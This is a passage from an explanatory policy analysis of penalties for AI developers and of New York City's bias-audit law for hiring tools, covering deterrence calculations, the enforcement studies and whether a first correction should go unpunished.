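where S is the money saved, p is the chance of a penalty and F is its size. If a thorough assessment costs $5 million more than a poor one and the maximum fine is $1 million, a developer that skimps is $4 million better off even if the state catches it every time. Hiring more inspectors would not change that.

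The table shows how likely a penalty would have to be before skimping stopped paying.

| Fine | Chance of a penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|
| $1 million: a first violation in one state | Impossible |
| $3 million: a first violation in all three states | Impossible |
| $7 million: a later violation in all three states | 71% |
| $600 million: 3% of a $20 billion turnover | 0.8% |

The third row assumes that all three attorneys general sue over the same model and each wins the maximum, which seems unlikely. The last row is also too optimistic, because authorities seldom impose the maximum. If the fine were a tenth of it, the chance of a penalty would have to be at least 8% to deter a developer. Even so, a fine that grows with turnover can plausibly deter a frontier developer, unlike a fixed fine of $1 million.

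Some developers will do thorough work anyway, because they care about the result or need it to build a better product, so the calculation applies only to the others.

### Suspension, publicity and liability

Suspending a model can cost a developer far more than a fine. If a model earns $10 million a day, a 30-day suspension costs $300 million, and a 1.7% chance of one outweighs the $5 million saved. But suspension also hurts customers, who may have built their own products on the model, so officials may never use the power, and the developer may guess this. A threat to order one dangerous feature switched off is more believable, though smaller.

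Publicity works best against companies whose customers are careful. A hospital that reads about Ostler's notice might cancel its contract, but most people who use the chatbot for homework will never hear of it. Publicity is also hard to undo, since few newspapers report a successful appeal as prominently as the original finding. An authority can reduce this problem by publishing the company's reply with the notice.

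Liability, meaning the duty to compensate people for harm, has no fixed maximum. The Illinois Act gives injured people no new right to sue, but it doesn't change their existing rights. A finding that an assessment was inadequate might help them prove carelessness.

Liability can deter ordinary harms well. If skimping saves a developer $5 million but adds one percentage point to its chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, the added risk costs it $10 million on average, twice what it saved.

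Lawsuits after the fact work badly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company saves $5 million by skimping on safety, which adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that does $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $50 million. But if the company is worth $20 billion, it can lose only that much, so its expected loss is $2 million and it still profits by skimping. This is the best argument for checking catastrophic risks before release instead of relying on lawsuits.

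### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, has the best-studied enforcement record of any law requiring an outside audit of AI. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has been audited for bias and the employer has given the required notices. The auditor must be independent, the audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary of it.

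The auditor calculates impact ratios. If software advances 50% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to reach any particular ratio. Its fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day apply to a missing audit or notice.

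#### What the students found

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in October and November 2023. The students behaved like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what they found and emailed the employers to ask about anything they had missed.

One study found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Eleven employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

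The study can't show whether the 95% of employers for which it found no audit were breaking the law. Some employers don't use such tools, and the law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it, and of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said it didn't. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders find no audit and can't tell whether the employer needed one.

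Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in 13 published reports were below 0.8. But employers with bad results had good reason not to publish them, so these ratios are weak evidence about hiring software in general. The sample also came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell University students, and shops or warehouses may behave differently.

#### What the Comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective".

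The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 hotline with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of those calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

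The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had published the results. This resembled the back-checks in Gujarat, except that the Comptroller was checking the regulator. All 32 companies were already known to have published an audit, so neither review covered the employers that had published nothing.

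The department had some excuse. Its commissioner at the time told the City Council that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job, and she described an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But the department seldom asked the city's technology office for help, although the office was available to give it.

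The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more carefully and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it had done very little to look for it.

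#### What has changed since

The department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, in January 2026, and later a bigger budget and more staff. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early actions over hotel fees, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies, but none under Local Law 144. By November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacted them. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

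Connecticut has drawn on Local Law 144 but left out its main feature, the bias audit. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, employers there will have to tell people about automated tools from October 2027 but won't need such an audit. Courts may still consider whether an employer tested for bias, which gives employers some reason to test voluntarily.

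#### What the record does and doesn't show

New York City's experience is strong evidence that requiring audits achieves little if companies decide for themselves whether the requirement applies and nobody checks. It is only weak evidence about whether outside audits work when companies have to get them, because neither study measured whether employers discriminated less or how much bias the auditors caught. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so the auditors may also have done very different work.

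Illinois will probably avoid the first problem because it has only a handful of large frontier developers to watch, and compute and revenue are easier to establish than how heavily a manager relies on a score. The attorney general will notice if one of them publishes no audit. The second problem could easily recur, because a state official who finds nothing wrong in a redacted report might be missing as much as New York City's reviewers did.

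New York City could fix much of its problem by requiring every large employer to declare each year whether it uses automated hiring tools and, if it thinks the law doesn't cover them, why. Officials could then check a random sample and punish false declarations, which would be much easier than punishing an employer for a missing web page.

### Should the first correction be free?

Letting companies correct a fault without a penalty has advantages. The rules are new and often vague, and a company that isn't afraid of a fine will usually fix the problem sooner and argue less. Snap replaced its inadequate assessment within seven weeks and paid nothing. An authority with few staff can also close many more cases this way than it could win in court.

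If developers can correct insufficient work after a notice without a penalty, they have a financial reason to wait for one. Suppose a developer skips $5 million of extra work, has a 20% chance of being caught, and has to do the work only if caught. Waiting costs it $1 million on average, compared with $5 million for doing the work at the start. Better detection reduces this advantage but doesn't reverse it, because the worst outcome is paying the $5 million later. At a 20% chance of detection, the authority would have to add a $20 million fine to remove the advantage.

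It therefore makes sense to allow correction without penalty only for companies that report a gap themselves, or whose files show a serious attempt at assessment before release. Ostler would probably qualify, since it tested honestly but overlooked two languages. A company with no assessment, or one that had already received a notice for the same fault, would not qualify.

Strict penalties add to the pressure to keep doubts out of the file. If an engineer's written objection raises the chance of a $100 million penalty from 5% to 25%, it adds $20 million to the company's expected penalty. Illinois's penalty for breaking a framework similarly discourages specific promises, because a developer that promises "appropriate testing" is much safer from a lawsuit than one that promises to test 400 conversations in each language.

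An authority can't promise to ignore what it reads in a company's records, since a company that knew about a serious danger and released the product anyway deserves a heavier penalty than one that made an honest mistake. But it can treat a recorded objection with a reasoned answer as evidence of a careful process. It can also penalize missing records more heavily than embarrassing ones.

In New York City, by contrast, an employer that suspects its hiring software is biased may well decide that it is cheaper not to audit it. Wright and colleagues calculate that one violation every day for a year would cost an employer at most $547,500 in fines, though the law doesn't make clear whether each tool, applicant or job posting counts separately. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit with a bad ratio gives a plaintiff a first piece of evidence.
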